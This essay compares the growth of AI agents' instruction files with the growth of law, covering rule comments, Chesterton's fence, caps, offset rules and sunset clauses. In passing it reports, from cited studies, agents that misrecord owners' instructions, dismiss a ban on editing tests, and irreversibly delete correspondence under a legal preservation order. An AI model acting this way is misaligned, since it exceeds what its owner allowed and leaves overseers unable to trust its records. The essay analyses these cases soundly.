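The result also depends on which model maintains the rules. The main run used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. When Opus 5 maintained the rules for 15 rounds, its rule sets without comments grew to 6.7 times the reference size. Comments reduced the surplus more than they did for the smaller models and raised compliance by 8 points, but the sets were still about 3.2 times the reference size. Stronger models seem to write more rules, and recording the reason for a rule doesn't always lead them to delete it.

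Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real instruction files that developers, some of them working with agents, had later rewritten. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every rule. Another model then pruned the old file once, with or without those reasons. An executor attempted 37 real tasks from the projects under each version of the file, and two other models judged how well it followed the rules that the developers had kept in their rewrite.

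| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developers' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Old file pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Old file pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti's headline improvement of 17.7% compares the two pruned files. Pruning with comments gained only 2.1 percentage points over leaving the old file unchanged. Oddly, removing seven rules without comments reduced compliance as much as the developers' removal of 84, though with 11 files and a single run, that may be noise. The experiment suggests that reasons reconstructed from a project's history can make pruning safer, which would be useful for the many files with no recorded reasons.

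None of the experiments tested what happens when the reason for a rule lapses, since the hidden requirements never changed. A comment that was true when written may later become false, and some comments are doubtful from the start. In one of Chakrabarti's examples, a rule required exactly eight uses of the letter "e". In a comment, the maintainer justified the rule by noting that the latest response had contained eight and still failed, which is closer to evidence against the rule. But the comment recorded the flawed reasoning, so a later maintainer could notice it.

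Research on code comments suggests that a wrong reason can be worse than none. *Inside Out* (2025) summarizes earlier work by Macke and Doyle, who found that incorrect comments could substantially reduce a model's performance, while missing ones made little difference. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), Pan, Sun and colleagues gave weaker models comments from a stronger model's correct solutions, and the weaker models' success rate rose by 17.2%. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), comments generated from faulty code could mislead the models repairing it by describing the fault as if it were intended. An agent that explains an old rule by looking only at the rule could easily describe its flaws as intended too.

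Chakrabarti warns that automatic deletion based on comments will sometimes remove rules that had real reasons, and advises keeping a person involved and exempting safety rules from automatic deletion.

Comments also can't fix R5 by themselves, because they help whoever maintains the file, and the harm in *The Memory Trap* came from agents acting on their notes. An agent that never sees the comment about paper will still reorder the $900 chair without asking. The rule itself has to state the limit, as in "Do not ask for confirmation on paper reorders". Even a visible reason may not be enough. One Opus 4.7 note recorded that the user had waived confirmation "when deleting a scheduled job", but it opened with a general ban on asking about irreversible actions. In all ten runs, the agent then deleted eleven years of correspondence that was under a legal preservation order.

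### How law records purpose

Lawmakers can record their reasons in several places. A purpose clause is a section of a law that states its aims. A preamble comes before the binding provisions. European Union legislation must state its reasons, and it does so in a preamble. Legislative history consists of the committee reports, debates and drafts that a legislature produces while making a law but does not enact.

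American regulation has an arrangement much like Chakrabarti's. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies that adopt rules after public comment to include "a concise general statement of their basis and purpose". The explanation appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, while the Code of Federal Regulations generally reprints only the rule. People who must comply can read the rule without the explanation, and an official who wants to change it can look up why it exists.

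When the reason for a rule lapses, what judges can do about it depends on who made the rule. They can drop rules that earlier judges made, as the US Supreme Court did in *Funk v. United States* (1933) when it abandoned the old ban on a wife testifying for her husband in a federal criminal trial. They can't drop a statute in this way, so they use its purpose mostly to decide which cases its words cover.

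The classic case is *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). An 1885 law banned helping foreigners to immigrate under a contract for "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired a minister from England. The wording covered him, but the Court decided that the law didn't apply because Congress had wanted to stop the import of cheap manual labour. The Court relied partly on a Senate report in which the committee said it would have preferred the words "manual labor" but had left the bill unchanged to avoid delay. The law had the same fault as R5, and the legislative history gave the Court grounds for reading it more narrowly.

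Textualists think the Court was wrong. They hold that judges should apply the enacted words as a reasonable reader would have understood them at the time. Justice Antonin Scalia, their best-known advocate, criticized the decision in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997). Congress voted on the statute, not the committee's report, and hundreds of legislators can support the same words for different reasons, so there may be no single intention to find. A long record also lets lawyers pick out the remarks that suit them, and lets legislators or their staff plant remarks for later use.

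Textualists also object that a law's limits are as much a part of the bargain as its aim. The 1885 law made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers and singers. A textualist can argue that Congress knew how to exempt a profession and did not exempt ministers. By the same reasoning, someone who stretches a rule to serve its purpose may undo a compromise that was needed to pass the rule.

Stating a rule's purpose in the enacted text answers the complaint that nobody voted on the purpose, but it doesn't settle how much weight the purpose should carry. For example, the Second Amendment to the US Constitution opens with a clause about the need for a well-regulated militia. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), five justices held that this clause does not limit the right to bear arms that follows it, and four disagreed.

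The objection about many minds matters less for an agent with one owner, who can usually say what a remark meant. Unreliable records are a bigger problem for such an agent, because it may write both the rule and the account of the rule's origin. In *The Memory Trap*, a user who wanted a file deleted said "You don't need to run it by me, just do it". Opus 4.7 recorded a preference for action without approval "even for irreversible actions", which the user had never mentioned. Quoting the owner's exact words in the record would let a later reader see the difference. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created silently. Owners may therefore not get a chance to object unless someone shows them the entry.

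### Chesterton's fence

When nobody recorded the reason for a rule, people often turn to a passage by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces it to a chapter of *The Thing* (1929). In the passage, a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can explain what the fence was for, and only then may he remove it.

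Chesterton's argument assumes that whoever put up the fence "had some reason for thinking it would be a good thing", as he writes in the longer passage reprinted in *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022). He accepts that the reason may have been bad or may no longer apply. But if the fence looks pointless, he thinks it extremely probable that the observer has missed something.

That premise is weak for rules that an agent wrote after a single failure. The maintainer that demanded three blank lines between paragraphs did so because of a poor guess about a complaint that hadn't mentioned blank lines, so a person who can't see the point of that rule has missed nothing. Chesterton's test also assumes that someone can recover the reason by thinking or asking. If the only record was a context window that no longer exists, nobody can meet the condition for removing the rule, and following the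 advice strictly would keep every unexplained rule for ever.

Primo Levi gives two examples in *The Periodic Table* (1975). An old varnish recipe called for two slices of onion in boiling linseed oil. Before varnish makers had thermometers, they had checked whether the oil was hot enough by seeing if onion fried in it. Levi himself had added ammonium chloride to a paint formula to rescue a faulty stock of chromate. The factory was still adding the salt years after the faulty chromate was gone. When a colleague questioned it, the veterans replied that one should be careful about removing it because "one never knows".

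Burget (2022), in *Chesterton's Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish*, contrasts the two stories and concludes that both teach us to find out why something is there. That is good advice when the reason is easy to find, but when it isn't, the decision to keep or delete a rule should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If an owner deletes the rule about blank lines and it turns out to matter, the result is one badly spaced document, and restoring the rule takes a minute. If R6 came without an explanation, the owner should still keep it, because nobody can take back a customer list once a supplier has it.

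Chesterton's advice also covers only removals, but an agent can disable an existing rule by adding a new one. R5 left the text of R1 unchanged but ended the check on every large reorder for any agent that follows the later rule.

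## Whether experience with law applies to agents

The case for borrowing remedies from law is an argument by analogy with three premises:

1. Statute books and self-extending rule sets both grow by reaction to incidents, and nobody has the job of removing rules.
2. In both, it is hard to know beforehand what removing a rule will do.
3. In both, surplus rules burden whoever has to follow them.

If so, devices that restrain the growth of law are worth trying on agents, though they may still fail. But each premise needs qualifying, and the qualifications affect how much an agent's owner can learn from a device's success or failure in law.

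### Why law grows

*Mozart and the Red Queen* (Ruhl and Salzman, 2003) explains why American regulation accumulates by quoting a nursing-home enforcement official who remarked that "regulation is always additive". Officials respond to a new problem by writing a new rule, much as the purchasing agent wrote R2 after a late delivery.

Ruhl and Salzman also describe a cause of rule accumulation that mostly doesn't apply to agents. Companies find a way around a rule, the government closes the gap with a more detailed rule, and the companies' lawyers look for the next gap. An agent usually has little to gain from evading its owner's rules. However, an agent in *The Memory Trap* dismissed a ban on editing tests as boilerplate, and an owner might well respond to that with stricter wording.

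*Testing theories of policy growth* (2024) tests several explanations for the growth of environmental policy in 21 rich democracies from 1976 to 2020. It measures growth by counting combinations of a target, such as emissions from factories, and an instrument, such as a tax or a legal limit. The average country had 40 combinations in 1976 and 115 in 2020. Formal ties between interest groups and the government raised the chance of a further addition by about 80%, and stronger public demand raised it by about 20%. Close elections made no difference. Worse pollution had no statistically significant effect, which does not fit well with the idea that law simply reacts to problems.

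Two of these measures are indirect. The researchers scored how closely governments negotiate with national associations, such as those of employers and unions, which isn't the same as how hard anyone lobbies. They also tracked pollutants such as carbon dioxide, whose levels would hardly change after a single chemical spill, even one that led to a new law.

The owner's requests are roughly equivalent to public demand. Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2019) argue in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that democratic governments can't ignore demands without losing legitimacy, but that each response adds to a stock of policies that slowly overloads officials and public debate. Lobbying has no equivalent in the purchasing agent's file, because no group defends R2. A large company's instruction file could be different if its lawyers and security staff each protect their own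 rules.

Some parts of government do have the job of removing rules. An Illinois statute required agencies to review all their rules at least every five years, but Ruhl and Salzman cite a case in which the agencies had not completed a review in over a decade. The legislative committee responsible blamed a lack of staff and money.

Ruhl and Salzman give three reasons why rules are hard to remove. The few who benefit from a rule organise better than the many it slightly burdens. Politicians get less credit for repealing rules than for new initiatives. And American courts expect an agency to give reasons for a repeal, which opponents can challenge. When California tried to trim its rules on canning low-acid food, some of them dating from 1925, an official complained after three years that the work had hardly progressed.

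An agent that deletes R2 faces no lobby or lawsuit. In Chakrabarti's account, old rules stay in instruction files mainly because maintainers have lost the reasons for them. The growth looks similar to that of law, but the causes only partly overlap. A remedy that failed in law because of lobbying might therefore work on an agent, and one that succeeded by changing politicians' incentives might have no effect.

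### Testing a removal

A government that repeals a law usually can't observe what would have happened if the law had stayed. The difficulty grows as laws accumulate, because the effect of one measure depends on the others. *More Policies. More Progress. More Problems*, a Cambridge University Press article about Adam and colleagues' book, gives the example that if smoking among young people falls in a country with warning labels, smoking bans, a higher age limit and prevention programmes, nobody can tell which of them worked. Those four measures allow 16 combinations, and a country can have only one in force at a time. Comparing countries helps, but they differ in many other ways.

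An agent's owner can test a rule much better. The owner of the purchasing agent could rerun 200 past orders with and without R2, using the same model and prices. The test would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand orders. It would also show only what the agent does, not what happens as a result. Without R2 the agent might choose supplier K for 30 of the orders, but the rerun can't show whether K would have delivered them on time.

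The effect of removing a rule from an agent is hard to predict mainly when the harm is rare or depends on how other people respond. For an ordinary coding rule, the owner can usually run the agent without the rule and have a program check the result. Lawmakers rely on expert review and scheduled reconsideration partly because they can't run this experiment, so an owner who can run it needs those methods less.

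### Who bears the burden

Ruhl and Salzman argue that a large stock of rules is a burden even if every rule in it is good. They imagine a kingdom in which each rule is clear, fairly made and worth its cost. As the rules multiply, people have to do more to comply and have to learn more about what the law requires. The rules also interact, so that complying with one can make it harder to comply with another. Ruhl and Salzman call this last problem a system burden and think it explains why companies break the law even when trying to obey it.

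Ruhl and Salzman's evidence is suggestive. In a survey from the 1990s, two thirds of corporate lawyers believed that their company had broken an environmental law in the past year, and nearly 70% thought full compliance was impossible. The US Environmental Protection Agency and a chemical industry association surveyed 27 plants on the causes of 47 enforcement cases. Human error tied with problems in regulations and permits as the leading cause. Ruhl and Salzman suspect that many of those errors came from overload, because the plants had large and experienced compliance departments. But the plant survey included no comparable plants with fewer rules, so it can't show whether overload caused the errors.

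A baker can ignore shipping law, but the purchasing agent loads R4, its rule on printer supplies, even when it is buying chairs. Skills are closer to law in this respect because they load only when needed. However, an agent can read 200 lines in seconds, and McMillan found that extra length didn't make Claude Code neglect a simple rule. There is better evidence that surplus rules waste money, create unnecessary work and make the file impossible for its owner to check.

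Not all scholars who accept that accumulation is a burden want to cut rules. Ruhl and Salzman argue that when the rules are good, every repeal gives up something useful. They would rather change the kind of regulation, for instance by setting targets and letting companies choose how to meet them. Adam and colleagues reject large-scale deregulation because accumulated policies have brought cleaner water and better public health. They would strengthen the institutions that implement the policies. Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues (2021), in *The more the better?*, likewise argue that the effect of additional environmental rules depends on a country's capacity to implement them.

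The equivalent for an agent would be to leave the file alone and switch to a better model. This is a serious alternative, since models' capacity to follow rules has grown much faster than any civil service's could. But switching models would leave surplus rules in place, and Chakrabarti's main experiment showed that agents can do equally well with far fewer rules. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a statute book, so the case for pruning is stronger for agents than for law.

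### AI rules read as statutes

Legal scholars and computer scientists have begun to treat the rules given to AI systems as legal texts, mostly to improve how models interpret them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys this work. Some of it aims to make AI systems comply with existing law, and some adapts lawyers' methods of interpretation or uses legal concepts as a model for trust and cooperation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model, which extends patterns from its training data, to a judge, who extends the pattern of past decisions to a new case. When several extensions fit equally well, both need a further principle to choose between them.

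*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiments. It opens with GPT-4 running an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a deadly epidemic outside, the model locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later applied the same rules differently and released them, on the grounds that keeping them there risked more harm.

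For a larger test, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for training Claude. Five open models judged whether 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in over 85%. These principles are vaguer than most rules in an instruction file, so the models would probably agree more often about a rule such as "run the tests before saving a change".

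The researchers then borrowed two devices from law. One was canons of construction, the rules of thumb judges use to read statutes, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the words. Giving all five models the same canon generally reduced their disagreement on the five most disputed rules, although a canon that helped with one rule didn't always help with another.

The other device was redrafting, which legislatures and agencies use to clarify the law. One model judged conversations under 12 different canons while another reworded the rule to make those judgements agree. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

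D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of readings that give each verdict. D is 0 if all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. The table shows shortened versions of three of the five rules, with their average scores on 5,000 other conversations.

| Original duty | Revised duty | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
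| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The readings came to agree partly because some rules now required less. For example, a cake recipe meets a requirement not to promote torture, but not a requirement to oppose it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, yet He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements don't necessarily match what the author intended. All 12 readings came from one model, so readings from another model might still disagree.

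Some critics think it is misleading to describe an AI model's rules in legal language. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, warn that Anthropic's talk of a constitution can obscure who holds power over the model and who answers for it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a training tool with no binding legal force. These are good objections to treating a company's rules as legitimate because they resemble law. They matter less for borrowing law's methods of maintaining a text, which requires only that legal texts and agents' instructions go wrong in similar ways.

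### Differences that affect the remedies

People make plans around existing law and hold rights under it. A family that installs solar panels because of a ten-year subsidy loses money if the government ends it after two, so lawmakers often protect existing cases when they repeal a law. The owner of an agent can delete most of its rules without compensating anyone. Supplier K, for example, has no right to the orders it gets under R4. But some rules protect other people. The company's accountant may count on R1 to catch large purchases, and customers benefit from R6 without knowing it exists.

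An agent can also be the author, subject and interpreter of the same rule. He and colleagues compare the writing, application and enforcement of AI principles to legislation, adjudication and law enforcement, which American government divides among separate institutions. The purchasing agent wrote R5, which excuses it from asking, and it also decides what counts as a reorder, with no court to review its reading. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve changes even to that constitution. A legal device that depends on one institution checking another therefore needs someone other than the agent to do the checking, such as the owner or a separate model.

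An owner can revise an agent's rules in minutes, so a mistaken deletion is easy to correct if any harm done in the meantime is reversible. But slow procedures give people time to object. American agencies usually publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before adopting it, whereas an agent's new rule can take effect in the next session, before the owner has seen it.

Finally, an agent's owner may replace the model every few months. Judges change more slowly, and earlier decisions constrain new judges. A new model can read an unchanged rule differently, as the five models did, or no longer need a rule that made up for its predecessor's weakness. It may also write more rules, as the stronger models did in Chakrabarti's experiments. After an upgrade, the owner may therefore need to review earlier decisions to keep or delete rules.

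### Questions for a borrowed remedy

These differences suggest what to ask of any remedy taken from law:

- Does it address a cause of growth that agents share? A device for overcoming lobbyists may have nothing to do in a file that no lobbyist defends.
- Can it tell surplus rules from rules that prevent rare but serious harm?
- Who applies it, if the agent wrote the rule and would also judge whether to keep it?
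- Will the growth move elsewhere? When formal rule-making became more expensive, American agencies relied more on guidance documents, as Ruhl and Salzman report. An agent with a full instruction file could put its rules in skills or memory notes.
- How much does the remedy itself add? Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "sedimentary accretion" of procedures that courts and legislators had imposed to keep agencies under control.
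- Does it still work when a different model reads the rules?
- If it removes the wrong rule, will the owner find out in time to undo the damage?

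## Limiting additions: entry tests, size caps and offset rules

An owner can slow accumulation by making rules harder to add. An entry test sets a condition each new rule must meet, such as evidence that the same failure has happened twice. A size cap limits the whole set, for example to 200 lines. An offset rule requires whoever adds a rule to remove one or more old ones. The purchasing agent worked under none of these, so a single late delivery was enough to produce R2.

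An entry test doesn't limit the length of a file, because any number of rules can pass it. Caps and offset rules do limit length, but they allow a bad new rule to replace a good old one. A one-for-one offset rule works like a cap set at the file's present size, and a higher ratio shrinks the file. If the agent removes k rules for each one it adds, a file of N rules has N − (k − 1)m left after m additions. At ten for one, the median file of 39 rules would shrink to three after four additions. A high ratio therefore suits a one-off clear-out, since an agent that kept using it would soon have to delete rules it needs.

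Every cap or offset rule also needs something to count, and each choice leaves a way round it:

| Unit | What the count ignores | How to meet the limit without cutting anything |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | How much each rule demands | Join two rules with "and" |
| Words or bytes | Whether the words are needed | Shorten the wording until it is ambiguous |
| Lines | The length of each line | Write longer lines |
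| Estimated cost | What the rule achieves | Estimate new costs low and savings high |

The six purchasing rules have 36 words. To meet a cap of 30, the agent could shorten R1 to "Ask above $500" and R5 to "Never confirm reorders". This would leave six rules in 29 words, but the shortened R5 might stop the agent from confirming an order with the supplier. Entry tests have a similar weakness, because an agent that must justify each new rule can usually write a plausible justification. The agent can also avoid any of these limits by putting the rule in a skill or memory note that the limit doesn't cover.

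### British Columbia's count

The Canadian province of British Columbia has counted its rules since 2001, when a new government promised to cut the regulatory burden by a third in three years. According to *Cutting Red Tape in Canada* (Jones, 2015), the minister in charge chose to count individual demands rather than regulations, because a single regulation can contain thousands of them. The nine regulations under the province's Workers Compensation Act contained 35,308 demands.

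The government of British Columbia counted "regulatory requirements" instead. Its *Regulatory Reform Policy* (2025) defines one as any step that people must take to use a service, do business or meet a legal responsibility. Writing one's name on a form counts as one requirement. The count covers policies and forms as well as legislation, so a ministry can't lower its count by moving a demand from a regulation to a form. The first count found 382,139 requirements, which the government later corrected to 360,295 because it had counted some twice.

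The province combined all three kinds of limit. The entry test was a checklist of ten criteria, including whether the rule was necessary and whether officials had compared its costs with its benefits. The responsible minister had to sign the checklist and explain any criterion the proposal did not meet. The offset rule at first required ministries to remove two requirements for each new one. The ratio was five to one at one point and later fell to one to one, with a ceiling on the total.

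Jones writes that the number of requirements fell by 37% in three years, but the government's table for March 2004, which Jones reprints, shows 268,699 requirements, about 30% below the first count. The count for ministries alone fell by 32%, from 289,866 to 197,222. The ceiling the government set in 2004 was almost the same, at 197,242, so it seems to leave out the public corporations and agencies in the original total.

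The Government of British Columbia's *Better Regulations for British Columbians Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) puts the count at 172,809 by March 2026, 12% below the ceiling. Nearly all of that further drop came before 2016. In the past decade the count fell by only 0.8% while the province's economy grew by 32%. This is good evidence that a government can stop its count from growing for twenty years, but it is less clear what the count measures. Jones concedes that a requirement a few people meet once a year counts the same as one that many people meet repeatedly. A ministry could therefore offset a demanding new rule by deleting a box on a form. The policy also excludes some arm's-length bodies that impose rules on businesses.

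The benefits are uncertain too. McLaughlin and Coffey estimate in *Regulation and Economic Growth* that the reform raised the province's growth rate by about 25% relative to other provinces, which would turn growth of 2% a year into 2.5%. But the same government cut personal income tax rates by 25% and abolished some business taxes, so it is hard to attribute the faster growth to the regulatory reform alone. Jones, who was an executive of the small-business lobby that campaigned to keep the ceiling, sees little evidence that the regulatory cuts harmed health, safety or the environment.

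Jones's comparison with Nova Scotia is useful whatever one thinks of deregulation. The province aimed to cut the time businesses spent on regulation by 20%, met its target and stopped measuring, so nobody knows whether the burden has since grown back.

### Offset rules in national governments

The United Kingdom started with a one-in, one-out rule and later required departments to take out two, then three, for each one they added (Social Market Foundation, *Reducing the burden of government regulation*, 2023). Renda (2022) reviewed offset rules in nine countries and reports that most offset the estimated cost of regulations instead of their number. Offsetting costs prevents a department from swapping a trivial old rule for an expensive new one, but it depends on estimates from officials who may want the new rule.

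Canada made its federal one-for-one rule law in 2015, by 245 votes to 1. Jones reports that by December 2013, when the rule was still only a policy, it had removed a net 19 regulations and saved businesses 98,000 hours and $20 million. A federal guide reproduced on GCcollab (2021) says the rule covers only administrative burden on business, so a regulation that requires a costly filter but no extra paperwork would presumably need no offset.

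In the United States, Executive Order 13771 (2017) told agencies to identify two regulations to remove for each new one. The Mercatus Center favours such limits, but its critique, *Regulatory Review Commission + Regulatory Budget = A Diet for Better, More Effective Regulations*, notes that the order covered only "significant" rules, about 8% of new ones. Agencies also couldn't repeal regulations that a statute required, and a later president could cancel the order, as President Biden did in 2021.

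Executive Order 14192 (2025) raised the required ratio to ten existing rules repealed for each new one. Agencies reported about 129 deregulatory actions for each significant new regulation, but the Code of Federal Regulations barely shrank, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that agencies removed much text.

The OECD's *One‑In, X‑Out* finds many problems of method and implementation that a government should solve before adopting an offset rule. It recommends a sound way to calculate costs, independent checks on quality, and making whoever owns a regulation responsible for finding the offset. It also advises using offsets alongside other tools, and Renda agrees that they work only as part of a broader mix.

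The most serious criticism is that offset rules usually ignore benefits. Jones quotes official American estimates that a group of federal regulations had costs of $57–84 billion and benefits of $217–863 billion over ten years. The group was only a tiny fraction of all rules, but deleting a typical regulation in it would have lost more in benefits than it saved in costs.

Supporters reply that officials would not review old rules if they didn't need offsets. Broughel (2017), in *The Regulatory Landscape in North Carolina*, argues that a cap triggers this review while leaving agencies, which have the expertise, to choose what to cut. One British Columbian official said that her role had changed from regulation "maker" to regulation "manager". The argument is reasonable when the people choosing know what each rule is for, but hardly any rules in instruction files have a recorded reason.

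### Waiting for a second failure

Most entry tests for agents are informal. Unblocked's *How to Audit and Fix a Bloated CLAUDE.md File* repeats a test from the software engineer Addy Osmani, which is to leave out anything the agent can find by reading the code. The test fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that project overviews didn't help agents, but it doesn't keep out bad guesses such as the five uses of "wilderness".

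Corroboration is a better defence against those. A rule takes effect only after at least two separate experiences have suggested it. Anthropic's advice to write a rule when Claude makes the same mistake a second time is a simple version. Waiting for the second mistake means that a recurring problem causes one extra failure. That is acceptable for a late delivery of toner, but the owner shouldn't wait for a second leak of the customer list before writing R6.

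*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated financial market. The agent could update its stored rules after each of five trading episodes, while the underlying model stayed the same. One version could create or change a rule after a single episode, while the other could do so only after two episodes suggested the same strategy under the same conditions. Scores in the table are relative to an agent that kept no memory, so zero means no benefit.

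| Test | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks similar to the practice ones | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| New tasks under changed conditions | −0.166 | +0.062 |
| Adjustment after the market's behavior reversed | +0.716 | −0.180 |

Waiting for a second episode avoided most of the harm on new tasks, but it hardly made the agent better than one with no rules. It also seems to have slowed the agent's adjustment when an old rule stopped working, though none of the differences in adjustment were statistically significant. The agent saw only two episodes after the reversal, so it usually couldn't replace the old rule until both were over. The test checks whether a suggestion recurs, not whether it works, so the same wrong guess made twice would pass.

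A stricter entry test tries the change before saving it. Lin and colleagues also compared an agent that saved revisions to a skill freely with one that saved them only if they improved results on practice cases without losing too much elsewhere. The test reduced harmful revisions from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent missed a better version in 16.5% of cases. With or without the test, results on the practice cases agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the test helped mainly by letting fewer revisions through.

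Even so, scores rose by 0.37 on similar unseen tasks and by 1.42 on unseen tasks under changed conditions. Rejecting more revisions was worthwhile in this experiment. The same is probably true for many standing rules, because an agent that wrongly rejects a useful rule can propose it again when the failure it addresses recurs.

### Ceilings in agent products

Unblocked, which sells an alternative to long instruction files, compares the limits of three coding agents. Anthropic advises fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md. Cursor recommends at most 500 lines per rule, its term for a file of related instructions. OpenAI's Codex by default loads up to 32 KiB of its combined instruction files and drops the rest without warning.

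These limits differ in what happens when a file exceeds them. Claude Code still loads a CLAUDE.md of 300 lines, so Anthropic's figure is only advice. Its MEMORY.md has a loading limit, and anything beyond it stays on disk without reaching the model at startup. With Codex, the cut could remove the newest rules if the agent adds them at the end, and the owner might never notice. The purchasing agent's last rule is R6, which protects the customer list. But a file would need more than 500 rules of that length to reach 32 KiB, so this limit matters mainly for very long files.

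Splitting an instruction file doesn't necessarily reduce how much the model reads. Unblocked notes that Claude Code also loads imported files at startup, so moving half the rules into an import shortens only the main file. Rules tied to particular folders save space because they load only when the agent works on matching files.

Some agent memories choose what to drop more carefully. In the rule-based memories that Lin and colleagues tested, confidence in a rule fell when bad results followed its use, which made the rule more likely to be dropped once the memory was full.

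In *We cut CLAUDE.md to 33KB. Eighteen days later it was 45KB again* (rulestack, 2026), a practitioner describes how the CLAUDE.md file of an agent that runs a small online shop grew back after being cut. On 18 August the agent's owners cut the file from 548 KB to 33 KB, mostly by moving procedures into skills and other files, and set a warning at 45 KB. By 5 September the file had reached 44,992 bytes, just under the warning threshold.

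The cap covered the whole file, including a log of recent changes at the end. The agent stayed within it partly by shortening the log, while the rules grew from 27,646 to 40,779 bytes. Most of the growth came from the owner's new instructions, which the agent recorded with their dates and exemptions. Nothing had become wrong, so nobody deleted anything. A cap on lines would have worked even worse, since the rules grew by 48% in bytes but only 7% in lines. According to rulestack, a test of the file's structure stopped the growth. This is a single account, and the cap was only a warning, so a hard limit might have worked differently.

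### An agent asked to keep six rules

In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) stated a limit in the agents' instructions but did not enforce it with software. The agents wrote rules for expanding the description of a legal case so that a search engine would find similar Chinese cases. One rule added synonyms for each legal term. An agent had up to 500 steps, and at each step it could write a rule, delete a rule or test a combination of rules.

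The prompt included instructions to "try to keep the total number" of rules within six, but also to be very cautious about judging a rule ineffective. Before deleting a rule, an agent had to answer seven times whether to delete one. If a majority of its answers favoured a deletion, it then had to choose which rule seven times, and a majority had to pick the same one.

Agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept 37.8 rules on average, while those on the much larger gpt-oss-120b kept 5.8. Tao and colleagues found that the small model gave more weight to the warning about deleting useful rules, and the large one gave more weight to the limit. As a result, the large model deleted some rules that worked almost as well as the best ones it kept, sometimes without testing them enough.

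A long list also made good combinations harder to find. Six rules allow 63 combinations, and 38 allow about 275 billion, far too many to search in 500 steps. On new cases, the best combinations from gpt-oss-120b found 61.6% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 60.5% for three rules written by people and 60.3% for Qwen3-4B's best. The number of rules can't by itself explain the gap between the two models, because the larger one also planned better tests. Tao and colleagues didn't test the models without the request for six rules, so the experiment shows that models differ in how well they obey a cap, but not whether the cap improved their work. An owner who needs a firm limit should have a program count the rules.

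### Five rules for the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent's owner sets a cap of five rules. The file has six, so one has to go, and the outcome depends entirely on how the agent chooses:

| Method | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the newest rule | R6 never enters | The agent may share the customer list |
| Delete the oldest | R1 goes | The agent can spend any amount without asking |
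| Delete the least used | Probably R6 goes | The agent may share the customer list |
| Delete the longest | R5 goes | The agent asks about large reorders again |
| Merge overlapping rules | R2 and R4 become "Order printer supplies, and nothing else, from supplier K" | The ban and its exception both survive |

Deleting the longest rule gives a good result only by luck, because R5 is one character longer than R4 and R6. The owner could prevent the worst choices by making R1 and R6 protected rules, which the agent can't delete without approval. The agent would still have to choose among four rules, and the file gives no reason to prefer one over another. The agent would have to know that the owner's remark was only about paper to see that R5 is the best one to delete.

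## Expiry dates: sunset provisions for statutes and for agent rules

A cap forces somebody to choose which rule to delete. With an expiry date nobody has to choose, because the rule ends unless somebody acts to keep it. Lawmakers call such a clause a sunset provision and have attached it to statutes, regulations and whole agencies. If the purchasing agent's owner had attached one to R2, the ban on supplier K, it could have taken any of these forms:

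| Variant | What would end R2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed date | 10 May arrives |
| Renewal after review | 10 May arrives and the owner has not reviewed K's record and renewed the ban |
| Expiry when unused | 28 days pass in which R2 affects no order |

A fixed date suits a measure that everyone expects to be temporary, such as R4, which the agent wrote during a shortage. Most sunset laws use the second form. Software for agents more often uses the third, because a program can count days without human input.

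### What reversing the default does

An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless someone renews it, whereas a rule in an ordinary file stays until someone removes it. The careful maintainer in Chakrabarti's model keeps any rule whose reason is lost. When rules need renewal, a rule that nobody can explain is the hardest to defend, so it tends to lapse.

The effect on the file's size depends on how often people renew. Suppose a team adds a rules per commit, each rule lasts T commits, and the team renews a share r of the rules that come due. A rule then lasts T/(1 − r) commits on average, so the file levels off at

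N = aT / (1 − r)

and a/(1 − r) rules come due at each commit. With five new rules per commit and a life of 20 commits:

| Share renewed | Rules in the long run | Rules to review per commit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 |
| 50% | 200 | 10 |
| 80% | 500 | 25 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 100 |

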